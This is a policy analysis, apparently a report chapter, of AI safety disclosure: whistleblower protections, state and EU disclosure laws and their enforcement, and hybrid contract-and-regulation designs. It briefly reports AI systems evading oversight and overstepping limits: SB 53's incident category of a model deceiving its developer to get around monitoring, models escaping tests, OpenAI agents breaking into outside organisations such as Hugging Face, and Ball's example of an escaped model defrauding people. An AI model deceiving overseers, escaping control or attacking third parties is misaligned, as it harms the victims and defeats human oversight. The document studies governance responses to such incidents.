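Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information to the press about a new model design. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also ask it to honour Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees.

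Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence or the rules it says the three broke. Both sides could be partly right, since people can break an unclear rule in good faith. Even if every dismissal was justified, employees who do not know what the rules forbid will tend to say less than their contracts allow. That could weaken agreements with evaluators, who depend on the goodwill of individual staff as well as the company's. For example, METR's right to interview a developer's researchers is much less useful if those researchers fear for their jobs.

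AI researchers have some bargaining power because their skills are scarce and they can act together. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition about the speed of AI development. The Attorney General of California quotes a warning by current and former employees in his complaint against the company. A public petition can express a general worry without revealing a secret, but an employee who wants to disclose a particular test result takes a much greater risk alone.

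### Laws that override promises of silence

The whistleblower provisions of SB 53, which the California Legislature passed in 2025, forbid frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that stop certain employees from reporting grave dangers to the authorities. Employees cannot waive this right. If they could, developers could put a waiver in every employment contract.

The rule would still be needed if employees had more bargaining power. A researcher in a strong position could demand more for staying silent but might still agree to it, and the people at risk would then be no better informed.

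The protection applies to "covered employees", whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. They need only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. Under an older California law, any employee may report a suspected violation of the law, including a violation of SB 53.

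| Whom the employee tells | Covered employee reporting a catastrophic danger | Any employee reporting a legal violation |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General or a federal authority | Protected | Protected |
| A superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | Protected, but the colleague must also be a covered employee | Protected |
| An outside evaluator, a company at risk or the press | Not protected | Not protected |

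The last row probably applies to the three OpenAI researchers, if they lost their jobs for sharing information with an outside organisation. Nolan reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said on social media that he knew of no law protecting such disclosures and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Bullock added that this did not make the firings right. In June, an OpenAI employee who understood the alert also could not have relied on these laws to warn Hugging Face directly. Even a report to the Attorney General would have been protected only if the employee had reasonable cause to suspect a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law.

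SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. The employee has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The developer's burden matters because employers usually give another reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. A court can also order temporary relief while a case continues, and it must consider whether the employer's action would frighten other staff.

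Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the person who made the report every month and inform their directors every quarter, except about allegations against the directors themselves.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes several gaps in the law. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee may find it almost impossible to judge in advance whether a new danger passes that threshold. It is also unclear how many employees the law covers. The civil penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, a trivial sum for a company with revenue above $500 million, though the employee can also sue for damages.

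California's SB 53 gives contractors no whistleblower protection, although developers often hire them to test models. Early drafts offered broader protection, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. Legislators also removed protection for outside evaluators late in the process. A confidentiality agreement can therefore still forbid an evaluator from warning a regulator, even about an imminent disaster, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*. Evaluators who want the freedom to give such warnings have to negotiate for it.

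Other laws protect some of these people. New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public, which can include danger to a single person. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of public companies who report securities fraud. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. Its protection extends to contractors and cannot be waived by contract. It also covers people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

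Congress has considered a broader rule. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger, with no threshold of 50 casualties. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed a similar measure that would also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Both were still proposals in August, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen them.

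### When mandatory rules do harm

Rules that protect weak parties can hurt parties that don't need protection. Schwartz and Sepe (2026) argue in *Deregulating Contracts* that this happens with commercial contracts. American law lets businesses decide what to trade, but it restricts their freedom to choose remedies, to decide how courts should interpret the contract and to set when it may be renegotiated. Schwartz and Sepe would repeal those restrictions or turn them into default rules.

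Schwartz and Sepe's main example is a 1985 case about a contract to bag minerals. Carborundum promised to send Lake River at least 22,500 tons over three years and to pay for any shortfall. Lake River had to install an $89,000 bagging system to do the work. Carborundum sent only 12,000 tons, and Lake River sued for the $241,000 it was owed under the contract. The court refused to enforce the shortfall clause because doing so would have earned Lake River more than full performance. Schwartz and Sepe think the two companies had chosen a sensible way to share risk, and that the court, which knew less about their business, undermined it.

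The same rule could undermine a sensible promise to disclose safety information. In the earlier example of a hidden flaw, only an agreed sum of at least 150 would deter concealment, but a court might refuse to enforce it. If a large bank and a frontier developer both want that figure, refusing does not obviously protect anyone.

Schwartz and Sepe add that well-resourced companies can often get around such rules by changing what the contract pays for. The bank could pay a lower basic fee plus a bonus of 150 if an outside auditor confirms that the developer has reported every serious flaw, so the developer would lose 150 if the auditor caught it hiding one. A small deployer could not afford the lawyers or the auditor, so a rule meant to prevent oppression may restrict only the weaker companies. The Data Act could have a similar weakness, because a developer that can no longer enforce an unfair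 liability clause can raise its price instead.

Schwartz and Sepe's argument fits contracts between frontier developers and large banks, cloud companies or other developers. Even between companies of that size, it applies less well to safety information than to bagging minerals. Schwartz and Sepe expect experienced businesses to learn from their results and to demand terms that get the other side to reveal what it knows. But serious AI failures are rare, so a bank learns slowly, and it cannot ask about an unreleased model it has never heard of.

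Schwartz and Sepe's argument hardly applies to a start-up that accepts standard terms, a researcher with an ordinary account or an employee with a week to sign an agreement. It also doesn't count against disclosure laws, because it concerns rules on remedies, interpretation and renegotiation. A legislature could let large companies set whatever penalties they like for breaking a contract and still require developers to disclose dangers to the public.

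## What do disclosure laws require, and what have they delivered?

Disclosure laws for frontier AI mostly require developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk, and require them to disclose much less about the dangers they find. Three American states and the European Union have passed such laws, but by early December 2026 only California's and the EU's were in force. The EU had been able to enforce its requirements for only four months, so there is little evidence of how well any of these laws work.

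### The three state laws

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, adopts the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The law lets developers choose how to manage the risks but requires them to describe their methods and follow them. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, it sets no particular standards for these descriptions.

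California's SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it tests for dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of internal use. With each new release it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require it to hire any. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.

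Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public cannot see these reports, and even legislators may get redacted versions, as CalMatters (2025) reported.

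New York and Illinois copied most of these provisions. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as apparently coordinated, with New York adding an oversight office and Illinois an audit. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident once it has enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. Large developers will fund the new office, which can add reporting rules. They must also file a statement naming their owners and a contact for officials.

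Illinois requires large developers to pay for a yearly independent audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the first such requirement in American law. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation and heavy influence from industry, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

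The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars audit fees that depend on the findings. The auditor can read the unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may require that this happen on its premises and forbid copying. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, a narrower question than whether its models are safe.

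| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation that triggers the main duties | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
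| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |

All three states let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. METR's agreements with Anthropic had similar rules, but METR could read the redacted text and say whether it mattered. The California and New York laws give no outsider that role.

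California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both penalty clauses cover only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would break the law without facing either fine.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act covers more developers and allows much larger fines. Any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to businesses that build on it, and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and the European Commission can add other models to that group. Developers of systemic-risk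 models must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

The Act does not define "without undue delay" in days, but a voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

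Most of the information goes to officials, who must protect trade secrets, so developers have less reason to redact it than if it were public. The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. If the company has a one-in-five chance of getting caught hiding an incident, its expected fine is at most €60 million. At the same odds in California, the expected fine for a single violation is at most $200,000, and a frontier developer could easily gain more than that by avoiding a short delay to a release. Bad publicity and lawsuits also discourage concealment in both places, but the Californian fine adds very little deterrence.

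### Alarming tests and unreleased models

The United States has no general federal duty to report, so a developer that finds something alarming in a test may not have to tell anyone. Public companies have a narrower duty to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, as Merken and Scarcella explain.

SB 53 fills only a small part of this gap. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. For example, the theft of a model's weights counts only if somebody is hurt as a result. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

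That exclusion has a good reason, because without it a developer would have to file a report whenever a safety test found a problem. But developers usually first learn of a danger through tests. If a test shows that a model can help design a weapon, the public will see a summary when the model is released. If the developer keeps the model for internal use, the state may get a confidential summary while the public gets nothing. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, concludes that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

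SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so a secrecy clause in a defence contract might override a duty to report to the state.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act's incident rules cover models that escape from tests. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, sets out the case that they do not. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a developer could argue that the rules don't apply to a model it never intends to sell. The Act also defines a serious incident as one involving an AI "system", which usually means a finished product, and lists harms such as death, damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure, so a break-in at a software company does not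 clearly qualify.

The opposing case is that, under the Act, developers are expected to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, that life begins with the main training run, and the code of practice explicitly covers cyberattacks. The July breach was also an easier case than some future ones will be, because it involved a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. If only the research model had been involved, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that it didn't have to report the breach to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch likewise warn that the Act might not cover future incidents.

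### Bills before Congress

Several federal bills would fill parts of the gap in American disclosure law, but Congress had passed none of them by early December. In September, two senators from each party proposed disclosure duties that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce (Gold 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Merken and Scarcella describe a separate bill that would make companies report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. This bill comes closest to requiring disclosure when a test alarms a developer but nobody is hurt.

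A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would require frameworks and transparency reports much like those in the state laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. For three years, it would also stop states from regulating how developers build frontier models, though states could still enforce general consumer protection and product liability laws (American Action Forum, *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*). If Congress adopted only the duties the states already share, the country would have one set of rules instead of three, but could lose Illinois's audit requirement.

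### What the laws have produced so far

The most visible product of SB 53 is a set of published frameworks, but it is hard to say how much the law added, because the legislature found that the major developers were already publishing such documents voluntarily. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares frontier AI rules up to June 2026, concludes that the more demanding state bills failed and that those resembling industry practice became law.

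Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework now risks a fine. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. Before SB 53, this dispute would have put only OpenAI's reputation at risk.

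The same rule gives developers a reason to promise less. Before the law took effect, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older safety policy as a separate, voluntary document. Separating the two lets a company take on legal liability only for commitments it is sure it can keep. If it later weakens the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Requiring a justification could be useful, since Zhu found that developers' explanations of earlier revisions often left out important changes. But the law sets no standard for how complete the justification must be.

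Nobody outside government can yet count the incident reports. California's first public summary is due from January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's by 2029, and the states will combine and anonymise the incidents in them. In the best-known test of California's rule, state officials decided that the July breach fell below the reporting threshold.

In Europe, OpenAI told the AI Office about that breach but filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems after the software library for programmers. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv, whose article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) adds that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

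Enforcement has gone furthest in Europe. On 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler. Huxiu reports that more than 30 developers received them. Those to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned agents that had broken into outside organisations, and covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the Office used its legal powers on the two companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Outsiders cannot see how much better the replies were, and the Office has not yet fined anyone under these rules.

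In California, the Attorney General's suit over the July breach is at an early stage, and no completed penalty case under SB 53 appears to be public. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that the law gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance, leaving it to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger regulation, but the law's first year fits the warning, since a watchdog made the Codex allegation and journalists uncovered several of the incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

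Researchers have scored developers' openness, but mostly before these laws could have had much effect. Wang and colleagues' study of White House promises stopped at the end of 2024. Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues published the 2025 *Foundation Model Transparency Index* weeks before SB 53 took effect. Companies averaged about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, but the criteria had changed, so part of the fall may come from harder questions. These scores can serve as a baseline. A fair test of the American laws would need at least another year or two of data, and ideally a comparison with developers too small for the rules to cover.

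Supporters mostly defend the laws as a beginning. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step, meant to produce evidence for later policy. Several people who worked on their report have since joined California's emergency office, Anthropic or OpenAI, so they know the subject well but have a stake in it. From the free-market side, John Bailey argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandated transparency is the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

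### The case against mandated disclosure

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), by the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, is the best-known attack on disclosure laws. They argue that lawmakers choose disclosure because it looks cheap and offends few people, but that it rarely works. For disclosure to work, lawmakers have to identify the right facts, companies have to present them well, and readers have to notice them, understand them and use them to make a better decision. Even if each of these five steps succeeded 80% of the time, all five would succeed only about a third of the time.

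They argue that one disclosure can contain more than a reader can absorb, and that even short disclosures pile up until people ignore them all. Simplifying each document does not reduce the number of documents, and a simple account of a complicated choice may leave out what matters.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider mainly had in mind ordinary people making unfamiliar decisions. Few people will read a framework before using a chatbot, so a law that relied on them to do so would fail. The main readers of AI disclosures are regulators, researchers, journalists and large customers. METR's staff could find the weak points in Anthropic's risk report because they read such documents for a living. One expert reader can also inform thousands of others, which someone reading a mortgage form seldom does.

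The quantity of disclosures is still a problem. Four laws will soon require every large developer to produce overlapping frameworks, transparency reports, audit summaries and quarterly filings. A state office with a small staff could miss a warning among routine documents, as OpenAI's own staff misjudged the June alert.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also worry that disclosure takes the place of better regulation. The state laws give this worry some support, since stronger bills failed and a federal version could block states from trying again. But legislators might not have passed the stronger bills even without the option of disclosure, and what they learn from disclosure may help them write such rules later.

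**Compliance costs** are a more ordinary objection. A law has to cover a class of facts, most of which will interest nobody. In the router example, revealing one test result cost the developer 4 and was worth 23 to everyone together. Suppose a law makes the developer reveal ten results at 4 each. If two of them are worth 23 each and the rest are worth nothing, the net gain is 6, but if only one is worth 23, the net loss is 17.

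Lawmakers have tried to keep these costs down. The main duties fall on companies with over $500 million in revenue, which can afford a compliance team. A developer can include a transparency report in a document that it already publishes. The states can also accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule, if Congress creates one. The costs will rise as New York and Illinois begin to enforce their own versions, and small differences between the laws, such as when the deadline for reporting an incident starts to run, will add legal work without producing more information about the risks.

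Developers also worry about exposing **trade secrets**. A detailed account of a dangerous capability may show rivals how to reproduce it, or attackers how to use it. The laws provide for redactions and confidential reports. These protect the secrets but recreate the problem METR had at Anthropic, where readers could not tell how much of the missing evidence had to stay secret. An official with full access could check, and the AI Office can in principle get that access. In Illinois the auditor sees everything, but the engrossed text lets the developer redact the audit report even when state officials request it.

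The last objection is that a duty to report findings discourages companies from looking for them, especially when the findings could help a plaintiff. The EU addresses this most directly, because the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to test them as well as report. California requires large developers to write and follow a framework that explains how they assess dangerous capabilities, but lets them decide how demanding those assessments are. The state's quarterly reporting duty covers "any assessment" of risks from internal use, so a developer that does few assessments has little to report. In Illinois, an auditor may catch a developer that skips tests, but only if the developer had promised to run them.

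### Evidence from restaurants, mines and company filings

Research on other industries shows that disclosure laws can change what companies do, but also that the evidence can be weaker than it looks. For years the favourite example of success was restaurant hygiene grades. In 1998 Los Angeles County introduced cards for restaurants to display to customers, showing an A, B or C from the latest health inspection. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) compared the county with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. Inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. Scores improved both in cities that required restaurants to display the card and in cities that made display voluntary.

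In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the fall in illness using more hospital data and separate records of reported illnesses. They found no good evidence that the grade cards had caused it. Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history shortly before the cards appeared, so illness there was bound to fall afterwards. The same method showed the same apparent benefit in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

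Their work concerns illness, not whether kitchens became cleaner, so it does not show that the grades were useless. But a letter grade in a window is about as simple as disclosure gets, and inspectors had checked the facts behind it. If researchers could mistake an outbreak for the effect of a law in such a well-measured case, they will find it much harder to tell whether a framework prevents AI catastrophes, which are rare or have never happened.

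The evidence from American mines is stronger. Since 2010, mine owners that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission have had to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. Those records were already on a government website, so the law changed only where people saw them. In *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017), Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd and colleagues compared these mines with mines whose owners do not report to the Commission. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, while labour productivity fell by 0.9%. Stock market reactions suggested that investors had started to notice the records.

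AI laws might have a similar effect if they put safety facts in front of people with power over a developer, such as its directors, investors and largest customers. But the mining law had the advantage that government inspectors wrote the citations, so owners could not choose what counted as a violation. Under most AI laws, the developer decides whether an event meets the definition of an incident.

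A study of more than 7,800 AI-related filings with US securities regulators classed about two-thirds as overwhelmingly positive. Securities law requires public companies to disclose material risks, yet much of what they wrote about AI reads like promotion. Some of that optimism may be accurate, since many of these companies use AI rather than develop it and expect to profit from it. Still, companies seem inclined to give a favourable account when a disclosure duty is broad and they choose the content. SB 53 also lets companies decide much of what goes into the frameworks it requires.

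### How mandates compare with contracts

A mandate reaches further than private contracts. It applies to every developer above the threshold, including those that would refuse an evaluator or a customer, and people without a contract can read the documents it requires developers to publish. But the most urgent facts go to officials, and the state laws do not require those officials to warn anyone in danger. California's law lets them share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. If OpenAI had filed a report about its agents in June, the law would not have required officials to tell Hugging Face.

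Voluntary agreements have so far produced more complete information from the developers that accept them than disclosure laws have. METR saw far more at Anthropic than the summaries state laws require. Only the EU can demand similar depth from an unwilling developer, and it has barely begun to do so. The information from contracts is also uneven, because each developer chooses its evaluators and can narrow the questions, whereas a statute requires the same minimum from every large developer.

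How quickly a company must disclose an incident depends more on a rule's details than on whether the rule is a law or a contract. If the 27 June alert had counted as a reportable incident, New York's deadline would have been 30 June, 11 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. California's would have been 12 July, during the attack. A contract can require notice within hours, but only of events that the parties thought to include.

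Neither approach yet provides a reliable way to verify what developers say. California and New York rely mainly on fines for false statements, but exempt those made reasonably and in good faith. That exemption might well have covered Anthropic's claim that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of research. METR could challenge the claim only because Anthropic had shared its private report. From 2028, the Illinois audits will give outsiders regular access that a developer cannot withdraw, but only to check compliance. The AI Office can go further if it has enough experts to use its powers.

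Whether mandatory disclosure costs less than private contracts depends on how many people want the information. Suppose five developers could each publish a report for 10, at a total cost of 50. If 1,000 deployers each wanted the same facts from all five, they would need 5,000 separate deals, which at 0.02 each would cost 100, twice as much as publication. If only 100 deployers wanted them, the deals would cost 10, while publication would still cost 50. A mandate therefore makes most sense for basic facts that many people need in the same form, such as which dangers a developer tests for and what it found. A hospital that wants to know how often a model misreads one type of scan would do better to ask for that in its contract.

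## Can law and contract be combined?

Legislators can set some of the terms for sharing safety information and leave companies to negotiate the rest. Several proposals do this, and they differ in how much choice developers keep.

| Design | What the law fixes | What companies settle |
|---|---|---|
| Default rule | The term that applies when a contract is silent | Whether to keep the term, and at what price |
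| Voluntary certification | Who may certify, and what certified developers gain | Whether to join, and which certifier to use |
| Regulatory market | The results developers must achieve, and a duty to use a licensed private regulator | Which regulator to use |
| Menu of rules | The options and the cost of each | Which option to take |
| Standard facts for insurers, buyers and investors | The format of the facts | Premiums, purchases and investments |
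| Confidential reporting | What developers must report, and to whom | Any further access or publication |

### Default rules that make developers speak up

Most default rules copy what the parties would probably have agreed, which saves them from writing it down. *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*, a 1989 paper by the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, argues that lawmakers should sometimes choose a term that the better-informed side dislikes, because that side then has to reveal something it knows by asking for a change. One of the paper's examples is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case of 1854 in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late and the mill stood idle. The court held that the carrier did not owe the lost profits because it had no reason to foresee them. A miller who wants cover for such a loss therefore has to tell the carrier in advance, and the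 carrier can then take more care or charge more.

A default rule for AI could say that, unless the contract provides otherwise, a developer must notify its deployers of serious incidents. Suppose a deployer would pay 20 for a careful developer's model and 15 for a careless developer's. Sending the notices would cost a careful developer 1, because it has few incidents to report, and a careless one 8. If deployers take a request to opt out as a sign of carelessness, the two developers earn these amounts:

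| Developer | Keeps the duty | Opts out |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 20 − 1 = 19 | 15 |
| Careless | 20 − 8 = 12 | 15 |

Only the careless developer asks to drop the duty, so deployers are right to be suspicious of the request. They also learn this before they sign, when they can still choose another supplier or add safeguards. Without the default rule, careful developers could still make the same promise voluntarily, but this would help only deployers who knew that such promises existed and noticed when one was missing. The rule also protects deployers who don't think to ask.

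Opting out is a weaker signal of carelessness if careful developers have other reasons to do it. A careful developer that fears its notices will reach attackers might put the cost of giving notice at 6. It would then earn 14 by keeping the duty and 15 by dropping it, so it would opt out along with the careless developers. A default can also cause problems when companies deliberately left out a term because they could not agree on it, since the law then gives one side what it failed to win in negotiation.

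Standard contracts are a more serious problem. A developer could cancel the duty in a line that few customers read, and if every developer did so, customers could learn nothing about any particular developer from that line. Lawmakers could make opt-outs conspicuous by requiring a separate signature and a stated reason, or a public list of the developers that have asked for an opt-out.

Even under a well-designed opt-out, a deployer can waive only its own right to notice. If the law also gave the router owners in the earlier example a right to a warning, the deployer could not waive it for them, because they never agreed to the contract. But if the law gives a right only to deployers, a waiver can leave everyone else uninformed too. A default rule can therefore help customers who don't know what to ask for, but a duty to warn outsiders has to be mandatory.

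### Certification in return for legal protection

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes limiting developers' liability to encourage them to accept outside scrutiny. A legislature would set up a commission to license private bodies with technical and legal expertise and proven independence from the industry. A developer could then choose one of these bodies, which would publish safety and security standards and audit the developer once a year. If the developer passed, people harmed by someone else's misuse of its model could no longer sue it in tort.

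The remaining steps enforce this bargain. The commission regularly audits the private certifiers and decides whether to renew their licences. A developer loses its protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and its certifier can withdraw the protection if the developer breaks the standards. The commission can also revoke the licence of a certifier that has been negligent, for example by ignoring a developer's violations.

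Ball defends the legal protection by comparing AI with other technologies that support much of the economy. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and he thinks making a developer pay for everything people do with its AI would be equally unreasonable. The comparison is imperfect, because a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and can often monitor its use, which a telephone company mostly cannot do. Ball's certifiers would check that developers take such precautions.

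The protection does not cover harm from a developer's own use of its models. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes from its test environment and starts defrauding people, which is close to what happened in July. Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI. But certification might have helped. Ball wants to govern whole companies instead of individual models, so a certifier could examine research models and internal tests.

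Certifiers might compete for developers by being lax. Ball's main safeguard is that when a certifier loses its licence, all of its clients lose their protection, including those that did nothing wrong. This gives developers a reason to avoid a certifier known to tolerate bad practice.

A numerical example suggests that this would limit the problem but not remove it. Suppose a strict certifier costs a developer 10 a year, a lax one costs 4, and the legal protection is worth 30. Each client of the lax certifier has a 10% chance each year of an accident that would make the certifier lose its licence, while the strict certifier is at no risk of losing its own.

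| Developers using the lax certifier | Chance that it loses its licence | Each client's expected loss | Each client's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.0 | 6 |
| 2 | 19% | 5.7 | 6 |
| 3 | 27% | 8.1 | 6 |

Two developers would use the lax certifier, and a third would avoid it. The commission also has to be willing to use its power to revoke. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument, and officials may hesitate to strip several large companies of legal protection because of one company's accident. If developers expect them to hesitate, the expected losses in the table shrink and more developers will choose the lax certifier.

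Some problems would remain even with strict certifiers. A developer with something serious to hide could decline to join and accept the risk of lawsuits. People harmed by misuse would lose a possible source of compensation, though Ball suggests the law could limit the protection to smaller accidents, such as those causing less than $500 million of property damage. The public may also learn little beyond the fact that a developer passed. Ball says governance should encourage public information about risks, but he leaves each certifier to write its own standards.

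### Private regulators with public goals

Ball based much of his plan on the "regulatory markets" proposed by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) describes a version that leaves developers less choice. Every company covered by the law must use a licensed private regulator, and it faces penalties if it doesn't or if it breaks that regulator's rules.

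The government also has a larger role in her plan, because it decides how much risk is acceptable. It might declare, for example, that a model must not help a terrorist develop a biological weapon more than existing tools do. Private regulators then compete to devise tests and rules that achieve this result, and the government checks whether they succeed. Hadfield thinks officials can judge results even when they do not know the best technical method. She also expects competition to attract investment into better ways of testing AI, which governments have struggled to develop.

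Her answer to the worry about lax regulators resembles Ball's. A private regulator gains customers by being cheap and easy to deal with, but it loses them all if the government revokes its licence. The threat of revocation is more believable when several regulators hold licences, because the government can close one and let its customers move to another. Competing regulators also have a reason to expose one another's false claims.

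These safeguards work best where failures are frequent enough to compare. The government could compare accident rates for self-driving cars within months, but comparing rates of catastrophe is much harder because catastrophes are rare. If strict regulation cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%, the customers of a lax regulator still have an 82% chance of ten years without one, compared with 90% under the strict regulator. Officials would have to judge the regulators by their tests and records, which requires some of the expertise the scheme was meant to supply. Hadfield accepts that everything depends on the government's ability to regulate the regulators.

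### A register that customers help to enforce

Hadfield also makes a simpler proposal, which she first put forward in 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Anyone who wants to deploy a frontier model in a country would have to register it with the government. The developer would disclose the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, the tests it had run, and what it knew about the model's capabilities and risks. The developer would not have to run any particular test or meet any standard.

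The government would keep these disclosures confidential. Hadfield compares the register to the tax system, in which companies reveal commercial details to the state without publishing them. She wants officials to understand the technology before they decide how to regulate it. A government with reports from every developer could also notice that one developer had found a dangerous capability that the others had not yet tested for.

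Commercial buyers would help enforce the register. A business would have to check that a model was registered before buying access to it, just as an employer must check that a new employee may legally work in the country. Businesses that did not check would face penalties. A developer that refused to register would lose these customers, even if it was based abroad and out of reach of the country's regulators. If officials discovered a serious danger, they could suspend the registration and quickly stop businesses from using the model.

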